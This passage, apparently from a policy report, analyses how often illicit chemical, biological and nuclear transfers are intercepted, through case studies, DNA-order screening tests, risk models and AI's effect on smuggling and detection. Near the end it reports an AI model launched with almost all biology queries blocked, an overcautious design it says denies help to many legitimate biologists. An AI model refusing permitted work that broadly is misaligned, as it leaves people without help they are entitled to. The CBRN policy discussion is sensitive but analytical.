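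Matching figures don't prove honesty either. If a buyer imports a chemical, declares it correctly and then passes it to a weapons programme, the two declarations still agree. The figures also can't be used to calculate an interception rate per shipment, because each "transfer" is a country's annual total of one chemical traded with one partner and may combine many deliveries.

Declarations match far more often for Schedule 1 chemicals. Both governments declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023, and only the receiving state declared the other. These transfers are few, and states must notify the OPCW of them in advance. So the 70 percent rate seems to reflect how states report bulk trade more than how much of it is diverted.

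The Stimson project built a shared electronic ledger on which the exporter and importer record the same transaction, so they can correct an error before it enters national totals. In tests with 49 chemicals and invented countries, the ledger flagged discrepancies early. It would not remove every cause of discrepancies, but if it cut the mismatch rate from 70 percent to 5 percent, officials might be able to investigate every remaining mismatch.

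### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin and used it in two major attacks, in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. It had bought the chemicals through companies it controlled. Purchases inside Japan crossed no border, and Japan did not pass a specific law against making sarin until April 1995. It is hard to say which rule a seller or an inspector could have enforced for much of what the cult bought.

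The first attack revealed that someone had made sarin, but not who. Police initially suspected a Matsumoto resident who kept ordinary chemicals at home and whose wife was a victim. In July, people living near the cult's compound complained about fumes, and soil tests there later found traces left by sarin. A newspaper reported the finding on 1 January 1995. Police had also been tracing chemical purchases, but they did not raid the compound until two days after the Tokyo attack.

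There is no reliable public count of the cult's purchases. Every delivery it needed for its first batch of sarin had evidently arrived before the Matsumoto attack, so none of those deliveries, whose number is unknown, was intercepted. This failure can't be used to estimate how often such purchases are blocked, because a group that a suspicious seller turned away would probably never have become famous.

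The cult's biological work left even less of a trace. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody identified the bacteria until years later. They were a strain used in animal vaccines, and no one is known to have fallen ill. If a release over a city can go unrecognised, the earlier transfer of a small culture between two laboratories is unlikely to appear in any record.

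### The Belgian exports to Syria

In September 2013 the European Union began requiring a licence to export certain chemicals to Syria. One of them is a common solvent that paint manufacturers use, but it can also be used to make sarin. Bellingcat (2018) reported that Belgian customs had brought a criminal case against three companies and two managers over 24 shipments of chemicals sent to Syria and Lebanon without the required licence between May 2014 and December 2016.

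Customs discovered the problem only after the chemicals had reached Syria, according to VRT News' *Flemish companies exported chemicals to Syria*. The public learned of the case in April 2018, when journalists and a Syrian human rights group noticed Belgian exports in UN trade statistics and asked customs about them. The Brussels Times' *Customs, not press, raised issue of chemical exports to Syria* quotes the foreign minister insisting that customs had uncovered the matter, not the press. The prosecution did come before the article, but the journalists had still found the trade using public data.

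The companies said they didn't know about the licence requirement and had supplied the same private customers for over a decade. They also said that customs had checked every export to Syria and had never refused one of theirs, and that the official database of legal requirements was out of date. A court in Antwerp convicted them in February 2019. Duane Morris' *Belgium* (2019) reports partly suspended fines for the companies, a suspended four-month sentence for one manager and a 12-month prison sentence for the other.

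All 24 shipments had succeeded, but they can't be used to estimate an interception rate, because the charges covered only completed exports and would have left out any shipment that customs had stopped. The count also depends on which chemical is included. VRT News quotes a journalist who says one company exported the sarin-related solvent five times.

There may also have been no weapons transfer to intercept. Belgian customs had no indication that anyone used the solvent for sarin and knew only of its use in paint. The authorities missed all 24 unlicensed exports, but if only supplying a weapons programme counts as the offence, the known total may be zero, which would make the interception rate undefined.

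Other records would not have filled the gap. The solvent is on none of the OPCW's schedules, so the comparison of imports and exports does not cover it. Belgium's regions handle licensing while the federal government handles customs, so Bellingcat had to look for licences in Brussels, Wallonia and Flanders separately. The Flemish authorities refused a licence for other dual-use chemicals bound for Syria in October 2016, while the unlicensed shipments were going on, so an analyst with only the licensing files would have thought the controls were working.

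Customs missed at least one more case. TRIAL International's *German and Belgian prosecutors urged to shed light on exports* (2019) describes a 2014 shipment to Syria of chemicals with both pharmaceutical and weapons uses. When campaigners asked the Belgian and German customs authorities about it five years later, both said they had not known about it. The campaigners then filed criminal complaints, but these do not prove that the export was illegal.

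### Test orders for synthetic DNA

The screening of orders for custom-made DNA is the one control in biology that outsiders have tested on a useful scale. Laboratories routinely buy this DNA from commercial suppliers, many of which compare orders with the genomes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. In 2006 The Guardian bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA from one company to show that such checks could fail.

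In a test coordinated with the FBI for *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2024) ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six filled the order and two refused, an interception rate of 5 percent. With the same limits as for the nuclear covert tests, the result is compatible with a true rate of 1 to 16 percent.

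That range is much narrower than any published nuclear test can provide, but it applies to one team's way of ordering. Suppliers might have refused a clumsier buyer more often. In the suppliers' defence, the customers were genuine biosecurity researchers, so a company that investigated them would have found no criminal. Selling the fragments, which are not themselves a virus, was also generally lawful. But a supplier that never noticed what it was selling can't claim to have judged the customer trustworthy. Esvelt also helped found a project that offers its own screening system, so he has an interest in showing that existing systems are weak.

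The rules on screening orders were unsettled in 2025. A 2024 American framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. In May, an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, but they missed the deadline. The US government's AI plan in July again called for mandatory screening in federally funded research, along with a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. In December, the European Commission proposed making screening a legal duty in the EU.

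Repeating the test would be valuable because there is now a baseline. With another 38 orders, researchers would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement in the refusal rate from 5 to 30 percent.

### Export controls on biological items

Companies and universities that send controlled pathogens, equipment or know-how abroad generally need an export licence. *Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* (Brockmann and Héau, 2025) finds that most licensing authorities' staff and budgets have not kept pace with growth in trade and in the number of controlled items. Officials may struggle to spot falsified documents about the buyer, and many electronic licensing systems can't exchange data with those of other agencies in the same country.

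It can also be hard to decide whether an item needs a licence, particularly if it is software or technical data from unfinished research. Smith and colleagues report that publicly available AI assistants often get this wrong in both directions, even when given the law and the control lists. An export that someone wrongly classes as uncontrolled stays out of the licensing statistics, which makes transfers harder to count.

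Few licensing authorities have said they use AI. The most concrete example in the 2025 paper is a South Korean system that makes a first classification of nuclear goods, not biological ones. Shared ledgers could reveal whether someone altered a buyer's certificate after submitting it, but not whether the certificate was false to begin with. Brockmann and Héau think interest in using these ledgers for export controls has slowed markedly.

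Their most useful suggestion for measurement is to have people pose as illicit buyers, with the help of AI, to test export and customs procedures. They intend these tests to find weaknesses, but like the nuclear covert tests, they could also yield an interception rate.

### Data that would make an estimate possible

Covert tests measure how a control performs against the testers. To learn how many real transfers go astray, a government could choose completed exports at random and check where the goods ended up. Suppose that a country licenses 10,000 shipments of controlled biological equipment in a year, and officials stop another 25 that were meant for illicit users. Auditors then trace 500 of the 10,000 and find that 5 were diverted. That suggests about 100 diversions in total:

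interception rate = 25 ÷ (25 + 100) = 20 percent

With only 5 diversions in the sample, the 95 percent range for the total is about 32 to 232, so the interception rate could be between 10 and 44 percent. The range for the rate is still wide, but it is based on evidence about transfers that got through.

As with the border tests, the sample would have to be random to give an overall rate. Auditors would also need access to the buyer's premises, which a foreign government may refuse. They would miss goods that left without a licence, as happened in Belgium. Comparing customs declarations with licences could catch some of those goods if the customs and licensing agencies share their files.

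Governments could learn more from the cases they already have by publishing the same few facts about each: the date of the first illicit shipment, how many shipments arrived, how many were stopped, and what first raised suspicion. None of this requires naming the chemical or the route. They should also record separately whether the exporter broke a licensing rule and whether anyone intended to make a weapon, because the Belgian case counts as 24 transfers under the first definition and possibly none under the second.

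## Detection probabilities in nuclear terrorism models

Anyone who estimates the risk of a terrorist nuclear attack needs some idea of how often the authorities would intercept the material in transit. Nobody has measured this, so risk modellers assume a value or include it in a broader guess, such as the chance that a plot succeeds.

### Bunn's 2006 model

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, breaks a plot into steps and multiplies their probabilities. A group decides to try for a weapon or the material for one, then chooses one of four routes. His example uses these values:

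| Route | Chance of choosing it | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black-market purchase | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Gift or sale by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

A group that gets the material has a 40 percent chance of making a working bomb, then a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it:

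chance that one attempt ends in an attack = 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 5.6 percent

Bunn assumes two capable groups, each with a 30 percent chance of making an attempt in a given year, which gives 0.6 attempts a year:

yearly probability of an attack = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 3.4 percent

ten-year probability = 1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰ = 29 percent

At $4 trillion per attack, the expected loss is $1.17 trillion a decade. By coincidence, 29 percent was also the average answer when Senator Richard Lugar polled security experts in 2005.

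Several of these inputs depend on an interception rate, though none is itself an interception rate. A black-market purchase fails if police catch the seller. The chance of making a bomb depends partly on whether the material reaches a workshop, and the chance of delivery depends partly on whether the bomb reaches its target.

Bunn's estimate of the number of attempts also depends on a guess about detection. He counted three to six known attempts in the previous 15 years. If these were the only attempts and two groups made them, each group had a 10 to 20 percent chance of trying in a given year. He used 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. That implies nine attempts in 15 years, of which a third to two-thirds became known.

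The estimated probability of an attack is very sensitive to the guess about what share of attempts become known. If only 10 percent became known, there were 30 to 60 attempts in 15 years. At Bunn's success rate, the ten-year probability of an attack would then be between 68 and 90 percent. The unseen attempts may have been less serious than the known ones, which would lower this probability.

### Adding an explicit interception rate

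Adding an interception rate to the model takes only one more factor. If each group that gets the material moves it in one shipment, and authorities stop a share *r* of these shipments, the chance that an attempt ends in an attack becomes 5.6 percent × (1 − *r*). Bunn's inputs probably allow for some interception already, so this may count part of it twice.

For comparison, the lower half of the table changes his other inputs one at a time, using values from the more optimistic of two examples in Bunn's *The danger of nuclear terrorism and what can be done about it* (2020).

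| Change to the 2006 example | Ten-year probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| Interception rate of 5% | 28% |
| Interception rate of 20% | 24% |
| Interception rate of 50% | 16% |
| One capable group instead of two | 16% |
| Yearly chance of an attempt 10% instead of 30% | 11% |
| Optimistic values for the four routes | 15% |
| Chance of making a bomb 20% instead of 40% | 16% |
| Chance of delivery 40% instead of 70% | 18% |
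| All five optimistic changes | 0.8% |

Raising the interception rate from 5 to 50 percent nearly halves the risk. Changing most of the other inputs individually has about as large an effect, and changing the yearly chance of an attempt has a larger one. If interception affected only black-market purchases, a rate of 50 percent would lower the risk only from 29 to 25 percent.

Disagreement about all the inputs together matters far more than uncertainty about the interception rate alone. The pessimistic example in the 2020 slides gives a ten-year probability of 27 percent, about 35 times that of the optimistic example. Stopping half of all shipments in the pessimistic example would still leave a risk of 15 percent. A precise measurement of the interception rate would therefore help compare policies but would do little to settle whether the risk is large or small.

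Bunn also used the 2006 model to compare policies. In one example, better security halves the success rate of thefts, cuts the success rate of black-market purchases by 40 percent and makes attempts 20 percent less frequent, which lowers the ten-year risk to 14 percent. In another, counterterrorism removes 20 percent of the groups and reduces the remaining groups' chance of success by 40 percent, and the published risk falls to 9.4 percent.

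The second figure is wrong because the published calculation applies the 40 percent reduction to the yearly probability, 0.034, instead of the probability per attempt, 0.056. The correct figure is 15 percent, so counterterrorism is about as effective as the other policy in the model, even though it had appeared more effective.

### Mueller's twenty barriers

The political scientist John Mueller also multiplies probabilities, but gets a much smaller risk. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, he lists 20 obstacles that a group would have to overcome in sequence, from corrupting insiders to detonating the finished bomb. Avoiding interception accounts for only a few of them. With a 50 percent chance at each obstacle, which he considers heavily biased in the terrorists' favour, the chance of overcoming all 20 is:

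0.5²⁰ = 1 in 1,048,576

If terrorists have a one-in-three chance of overcoming each of Mueller's 20 barriers, their chance of overcoming all of them is about 1 in 3.5 billion. Even odds at each barrier give Mueller's higher figure, about 1 in a million. Bunn's estimate of 5.6 percent per attempt is nearly 60,000 times that higher figure.

Small changes in the chance of passing each barrier have a large effect over 20 barriers. A group with an 80 percent chance at each would succeed about 1 percent of the time, and one with a 90 percent chance would succeed 12 percent of the time. The result also depends on the number of barriers, which depends partly on how finely the analyst divides the plot. Splitting an obstacle with a 50 percent chance of success into two, each with a 50 percent chance, would halve the final probability, though the task would be no harder.

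Multiplying the probabilities of passing each barrier is valid only if each probability is the chance for a group that has already passed all the earlier barriers. Such a group is probably much more capable than average. Suppose there are 20 barriers, and one group in 100 has a 90 percent chance of passing each barrier while the other 99 have a 50 percent chance. The average chance at the first barrier is 50.4 percent, and raising that to the 20th power gives a chance of about 1 in 900,000 of passing them all. The true average is about 1 in 800, because nearly all the successes come from the one capable group.

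Mueller's list still helps correct accounts that treat stolen HEU as a finished bomb, but the final odds are much less reliable than the list.

### Layers that fail together

In *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007), Michael Levi uses a similar chain of obstacles to argue for a broad defence, in which materials security, police work and intelligence could combine to make a plot fail. According to Potter's review of the book, *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Levi starts from the fact that terrorists must complete every step while the defence needs to succeed only once. Controls that look weak on their own may therefore work well together, so Levi wants governments to judge and test the whole system.

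The usual formula for layered detection, meaning several successive checks, is:

overall interception rate = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

Each *p* is the chance that one layer stops a shipment, and each bracket is the chance that the layer misses it. Three layers that each stop 30 percent of shipments would together stop 1 − 0.7³ = 66 percent if they were independent. They would stop only 30 percent if all three caught the same shipments, and 90 percent if each caught different ones. Testing each layer separately would give the same results in all three cases.

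Even if the layers work independently, the formula overestimates the interception rate when some smugglers are harder to catch than others. Suppose that half of smugglers are amateurs, whom each layer has a 50 percent chance of stopping, and half are professionals, for whom the chance is 10 percent. The average for each layer is still 30 percent, but the three layers together stop 88 percent of the amateurs and 27 percent of the professionals, or 57 percent overall. Potter complains that Levi never defines the "realistic threats" that the defence should be able to stop. In this example, the interception rate is more than three times as high if those threats are amateurs rather than professionals.

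Layers of defense can also depend on the same equipment. Scientific American's *Detecting Nuclear Smuggling* describes the American "layered defense" as built largely around radiation detectors. A shipment that one detector misses is more likely than the average shipment to get past another of the same type.

People can also cause several layers of security to fail together. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies committee report, notes that insiders are allowed through many of a site's layers. It also describes a 2012 intrusion at Y-12, a Tennessee site that stores highly enriched uranium, in which an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters passed three alarmed fences and reached the storage building before a guard confronted them. If each fence had an independent 90 percent chance of stopping them, they would get past all three in only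 one of every 1,000 attempts on average. The committee blames "a profound breakdown of security culture", which can weaken every layer at once.

Wein, Wilkins and colleagues (2006), in *Preventing the Importation of Illicit Nuclear Materials in Shipping Containers*, modelled an 11-layer system for finding a nuclear weapon, or material for one, in a container bound for the United States. The layers include certification of shippers, seals, software that picks out suspicious cargo, radiation detectors, imaging and manual searches, at both foreign and American ports. Some layers determine whether a shipment reaches the others. The researchers used the model to look for the best inspection strategy within a budget and without causing too much congestion.

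Wein and colleagues found that the policies of the time were unlikely to detect a shipment. Eleven independent layers that each caught 10 percent of shipments would together catch 69 percent, so the number of layers did not reliably show how effective the system was.

Suppose that software flags 30 percent of illicit containers, and that only flagged containers go through three further tests, each with an 80 percent chance of detection. The overall detection rate can't exceed 30 percent, because the other 70 percent of illicit containers never reach the tests. An analyst who applied the formula to the three tests alone would overestimate the rate at 99 percent.

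Wein and colleagues estimated that testing enough containers to have a high chance of detecting a plutonium weapon, using the equipment of the time, would cost several billion dollars a year in American ports. Testing overseas would cost about five times as much. They also saw an urgent need for better ways to detect HEU.

Detection equipment has changed since 2006, but the interception rate still depends on which containers are selected for inspection. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) reports that US customs typically inspects about 3 percent of arriving containers, mainly those that an algorithm considers high-risk. If the algorithm made an illicit container ten times as likely as average to be selected, about 30 percent of illicit containers would be inspected. The interception rate also depends on how often inspections find the material and on what other checks catch.

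Some layers of detection are required by law but mostly not in place. A 2007 law requires every US-bound container to be scanned before it leaves a foreign port, but the government has waived the requirement every two years since. The 2024 report also found that no single agency leads the effort to detect and intercept nuclear material, which makes it less likely that anyone is measuring how the layers perform together.

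Covert tests of the whole chain could distinguish a joint rate of 30 percent from one of 66 percent. By the statistical standards used earlier, 12 attempts would be enough. Each attempt would have to continue through all three layers without any officer knowing it was a test, which is much harder to arrange than a test of one border post.

### Adversaries who adapt

Many risk models use an event tree, a diagram in which each step branches into possible outcomes with fixed probabilities. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a 2008 National Academies review of a US bioterrorism assessment, concludes that event trees alone are not enough to model terrorism, because terrorists are intelligent adversaries who make decisions.

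Suppose smugglers can choose between two routes, one with a 20 percent chance of interception and the other with 60 percent. An analyst who assumes they split evenly estimates an average of 40 percent. If the government raises the chance of interception on the better-guarded route to 90 percent, the analyst's estimate rises to 55 percent. But smugglers who know which route is weaker were already using it, so their chance of being caught is still 20 percent.

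Bunn makes the same criticism in his 2020 slides. He writes that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, will try to find the least protected site and to make the main system and its backup fail together. His 2006 article lets the frequency of attempts fall as security improves, but the analyst has to supply the size of that drop. He also warns that some groups may respond to better security by recruiting more people and improving their tactics.

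According to the National Academies' 2023 report, there are too few past cases to estimate the probability of nuclear terrorism from experience. Analysts often have only expert judgement to rely on, and experts have their own biases. The committee is therefore unsure how useful an estimate of the overall risk is for policy. It sees more value in narrower questions, such as how likely a particular detector is to pick up a given level of radiation, or which of two investments reduces risk more.

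Experience since 2006 shows how weak the direct evidence is. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog, quotes an estimate by the physicist Richard Garwin that there was a 20 percent chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in the next year. The blogger thought that the true figure was about a tenth of that. No such explosion has happened in the 19 years since. If the yearly risk had stayed constant, the chance of this would be:

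| Estimate | Yearly risk | Chance of 19 years without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Garwin | 20% | 1% |
| Bunn's 2006 example | 3.4% | 52% |
| The blogger | 2% | 68% |
| Mueller, with Bunn's 0.6 attempts a year | less than 0.0001% | almost 100% |

The record is strong evidence against a constant risk of 20 percent. But it is only about twice as likely under Mueller's estimate of the yearly risk as under Bunn's, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

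Bunn admits that nobody can calculate the risk reliably. He defends the model as a way to make assumptions explicit, and he invites readers who disagree with his numbers to substitute their own. An official who chooses between border detectors and better locks is already guessing how well each works, and writing the guess down lets other people check it. Readers can find and correct the error in Bunn's counterterrorism example only because he published his working.

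The Academies' committee largely agrees, calling risk analysis a powerful tool for clarifying assumptions. The remaining dispute is mostly about the headline number, 29 percent. A reader who remembers that figure but forgets the inputs may be worse off than one who never saw the model, so it is probably better to present the results as a pair of contrasting examples, as the 2020 slides do.

### Deterrence without seizures

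A control can also reduce risk by persuading people not to try. Bunn expects a group's chance of making an attempt to depend heavily on how likely it thinks success is. Levi makes a similar argument about border controls and, according to Potter, cites US drug enforcement estimates that cocaine leaving South America for the United States in 2004 had a 35 to 70 percent chance of arriving. Those odds may be acceptable to drug traffickers, who can absorb losses, but not to a group that hates to fail and has only one small stock of nuclear material.

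Deterrence makes seizures a poor measure of success. In Bunn's example, groups make six attempts in a decade and get the material in 20 percent of them. Suppose that a new control stops half of the resulting shipments:

| | Attempts in ten years | Expected seizures | Chance of no seizures | Ten-year probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 6 | 0 | 100% | 29% |
| Control, no deterrence | 6 | 0.6 | 53% | 16% |
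| Control halves attempts | 3 | 0.3 | 73% | 8% |
| Control cuts attempts by 90% | 0.6 | 0.06 | 94% | 2% |

The more people the control deters, the safer the world is and the fewer seizures there are. A budget official who judged the control by seizures would rank a version that deters nobody above one that deters nearly everyone, and would probably see no difference between the latter and having no control.

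Supporters of a useless control can also use this argument to defend it, since they can always attribute an empty seizure record to deterrence. To test the claim, an analyst would need evidence about people who considered smuggling and gave up, such as captured documents or interviews. Mueller cites a memo found on an al Qaeda laptop in 2004, which advised members to "make use of that which is available" and not waste time on what was beyond their reach. The memo suggests that difficulty puts some terrorists off, but it is weaker evidence that they feared being caught at a border.

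Deterrence depends on the interception rate smugglers expect, which could be very different from the real one. Drug traffickers can learn from thousands of shipments, but the Academies' 2023 report notes that real sellers and buyers of weapon-usable material are rare, so they have little experience to learn from. This gives governments some room to influence what smugglers expect. Levi favours stings aimed at buyers, partly because they would make terrorists less confident of completing a purchase. Someone who gives up nuclear smuggling may still turn to another weapon, a risk that a model of nuclear attacks doesn't include.

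## Whether AI assistance changes the chance of being caught

AI could lead more people to attempt illicit transfers, make each attempt harder or easier to catch, and help the authorities get better at detecting them. A seizure count combines all three effects.

Suppose that smugglers attempt 100 shipments a year and the authorities stop 30 percent of them. Suppose also that AI then doubles the number of attempts, and the share of shipments they stop falls to 20 percent.

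| | Attempts | Interception rate | Seized | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| Only the number of attempts changes | 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 |
| Only the interception rate changes | 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Both change | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |
| Both change, then detection improves | 200 | 65% | 130 | 70 |

The number of shipments that get through more than doubles, from 70 to 160. Seizures also rise, from 30 to 40, so an official who looked only at seizures could report an improvement. Most of the increase in successful shipments comes from the extra attempts, which would add 70 at the old interception rate. The lower rate alone would add only 10. To bring the number back to 70, the authorities would have to stop 65 percent of attempts.

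Seizures rise whenever attempts grow by a larger factor than the interception rate shrinks. Here, attempts double and the rate falls to two-thirds of its earlier level, so seizures rise by a third. But 40 seizures could also result from 100 attempts at an interception rate of 40 percent, in which case control has improved.

Even the true interception rate can be misleading if AI changes who is smuggling. Suppose police catch 30 of 100 smugglers, each carrying one shipment. AI then brings in 100 novices, and police still catch 30 of the original smugglers. If they also catch 60 of the novices, the rate rises to 45 percent, but the number of shipments that get through rises from 70 to 110. If they catch only 10 of the novices, the rate falls to 20 percent, even though the original smugglers are no harder to catch.

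### Mistakes that AI might prevent

Past interception rates mostly describe people who worked without AI, and some of them were caught because they made mistakes. *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026) looks at how AI could help countries such as North Korea and Iran pay for weapons programmes. Arnold, a fellow at the British defence think tank RUSI, served on the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. He writes that the people behind shell companies have to keep a lot of paperwork in order, and that errors are "a common way of getting caught". In one case, errors in a ship's registration led UN investigators to evasion networks they hadn't known about.

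Suppose 18 of the 30 interceptions in the first row of the table began with a smuggler's mistake, and AI prevents half of those mistakes. The interception rate falls to 21 percent if police have no other way to catch those nine smugglers. If police still catch 30 percent of the nine, the rate is about 24 percent.

This argument applies better to procurement networks than to sales of stolen HEU. Among the HEU and plutonium seizures where it is known what led to them, none is known to have begun with a paperwork error. AI can also introduce errors. Smith and colleagues at SIPRI found that public AI assistants often misjudge whether a biological item needs an export licence.

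Arnold's main finding is that AI adds speed and scale to existing methods more than it creates new ones. That could still lower the interception rate. If investigators can stop at most 30 shipments a year, an increase from 100 attempts to 200 cuts the rate from 30 percent to 15 percent, even if no single attempt is harder to spot.

He also expects AI agents to make networks harder to shut down, because software could keep running after police arrest the people in charge. In the earlier example of 100 networks that each planned ten shipments, each network ended at its first seizure, and about 590 shipments arrived. If the networks carry on after a seizure, 900 arrive and seizures rise from 65 to 100, but the interception rate is still 10 percent, so an analyst who tracked only the rate would miss the change.

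Most of this is a forecast. Arnold did his research between June and November 2025 with funding from the US State Department. He interviewed AI experts, talked informally with officials and others, and reviewed official reports and other literature. These methods can show what specialists expect, but not how many shipments the authorities miss. His clearest North Korean example concerns remote IT workers who used AI to get jobs under false identities. Those jobs earn money for the government, which is different from getting a controlled machine part past customs. He also quotes the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, which in 2025 called the evidence on AI "too nascent to draw conclusions".

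None of the roughly 20 case studies in the US Treasury's 2026 risk assessment mentions AI. The assessment refers only to "new and emerging technologies", and Treasury expects governments and other groups to speed up their search for weak controls. In one case, an Arizona woman helped North Korean IT workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies between October 2020 and October 2023, in a scheme that brought in over $17 million. Most of that period came before AI chatbots were widely available, so the case shows how much North Korea could do without much help from AI.

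The Treasury's cases don't mention AI, but this is only weak evidence that smugglers aren't using it. Investigations take years, so an assessment with data up to January 2026 largely describes what people did before 2025. Prosecutors also have little reason to mention how a defendant wrote a false document, since the offence is the same with or without AI. Arnold recommends that the group of countries now monitoring sanctions on North Korea set up a team to track North Korea's use of AI, which would at least start a record.

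### What AI cannot supply

The opposing argument is that paperwork was never the main obstacle. Someone who wants HEU needs a person who has some and is willing to sell it, and AI can't produce the uranium or make the buyer and seller trust each other. The buyer still has to deal with strangers, who may be swindlers or undercover police, and somebody has to handle the material without getting hurt.

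This argument is strong for highly enriched uranium but much weaker for dual-use goods, whose sellers are often ordinary companies that want the business. The Belgian firms that exported chemicals to Syria without licences had supplied the same customers for over a decade, so those customers didn't need to find a criminal willing to sell. AI is therefore more likely to lower the interception rate for equipment and chemicals than for weapon-usable material.

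Researchers also disagree about how much protection practical difficulty provides. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) disputes the common view that making a biological weapon depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to write down. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. He evidently obtained the ingredients too, so the case is also a reason not to rely too heavily on material controls. But ingredients for explosives are far more common than highly enriched uranium, so the case doesn't show that someone like him could get enough uranium for a bomb.

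#### Traces in company logs

A smuggler who asks an AI system for help may leave a record with the company that runs it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse and conventional weapons development. Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and other companies when it thought this was appropriate. Police already depend heavily on tips, and AI companies could become a new source.

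Suppose the authorities stop 20 percent of attempts on their own, and company reports lead them to 10 percent of the rest. The interception rate rises to 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28 percent, nearly the original 30, and 144 of 200 attempts still get through.

Nobody outside the companies knows whether 10 percent is realistic. Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable or novel, so they can't show what share of misuse it catches. Its monitoring has also had gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's classifiers, the software meant to block help with biological weapons, did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in an August 2026 Risk Report. Company logs also don't cover copies of models that people run on their own computers.

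False alarms limit what companies can usefully report. If a classifier wrongly flagged one innocent chat in 10,000, 133 million chats would produce about 13,000 false alarms. Companies can instead refuse whole subjects. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, because people can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. That reduces the chance of helping a weapon-maker, but it also denies help to a great many legitimate biologists.

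### AI used for detection

Customs and licensing officials can use AI too. The best-documented project on nuclear trade is by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes how the project searched commercial shipping records for companies that might be buying goods for weapons programmes.

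The body of the study reports that a model found up to twice as many shipments by companies already on a list of suspects, because it recognised the companies even when the records spelled their names differently. Arterburn and colleagues write that this model does not perform well at finding new companies. However, the project is best known for finding twice as many high-risk companies as earlier manual work, a claim that appears in the study's summary and in NTI's press release, *Machine Learning Boosts Capacity to Expose Illicit Nuclear Trade, New Study Finds*.

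Finding more shipments by known suspects is still useful. If the model really doubled the number found, ordinary name-matching had been missing at least half of these shipments.

#### What is known about its errors

In one test, the name-matching model flagged 46 of 6,179 new shipments. Analysts checked the flags in about an hour and found two false positives, so 96 percent were correct (95 percent interval, 85 to 99 percent). A flag counted as correct if the shipment belonged to a listed company, whether or not the goods were illicit.

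The study gives no miss rate for this test. Measuring one would require checking shipments that the model did not flag. If analysts had checked a random 300 of those 6,133 shipments and found no listed companies, they could have said with 95 percent confidence that the model missed at most about 61 shipments involving listed companies. The model might therefore have found only 42 percent of all such shipments. To show that it found at least 90 percent, analysts would have had to check around 2,800 unflagged shipments and find no listed companies.

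Two other methods looked for companies that nobody had listed:

| Method | Companies or leads | Later added to a US export control list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared suppliers, Pakistan | 3,080 companies | at least 6 | 0.2% |
| Anomaly detection, 4.3 million records | 50 leads | at least 4 | 8% |

The first method began with 55 known Pakistani buyers, identified their foreign suppliers, and looked for those suppliers' other Pakistani customers. The second used an autoencoder, a model that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary data and reconstructs unfamiliar data poorly. Analysts then investigated the shipments it reconstructed worst.

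The shares in the table are not accuracy rates, because the US government may not yet have listed a guilty company and can list a company on suspicion. Many of the 3,080 may be ordinary businesses that happened to share a supplier with a suspect. The 8 percent is more encouraging, but it is based on only 50 leads, so the 95 percent range runs from 2 to 19 percent.

The autoencoder also has a weakness that more data would not fix. The engineers trained it on "normal" trade, meaning all shipments except those of companies already linked to a weapons programme. Any undiscovered illicit shipment was therefore in the training data as an example of normal trade. The model may be worst at spotting the networks that have escaped notice the longest.

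Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* (2021) quotes Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who warned that smugglers who knew about the tool could change their behaviour. He also doubted that the study had shown that the benefits justified the cost. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary who co-chairs the Nuclear Threat Initiative, saw "enormous deterrent value" in the tool. Both could be right, but only Lyman's concern is easy to test, by hiding invented smuggling networks in the data and counting how many the tool finds.

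None of these finds was an interception. In the project's fastest example, analysts circulated their findings within two days of a suspicious shipment's arrival, which was too late to intercept it. Such findings can still help a government blacklist the buyer and stop the next delivery.

#### Rare crimes and false alarms

Systems that screen trade for weapons-related goods have to find a few illicit shipments among a huge number of lawful ones. WCO News, the magazine of the World Customs Organization, describes this rarity as an advantage because unusual goods stand out. The rarity also makes false alarms a serious problem.

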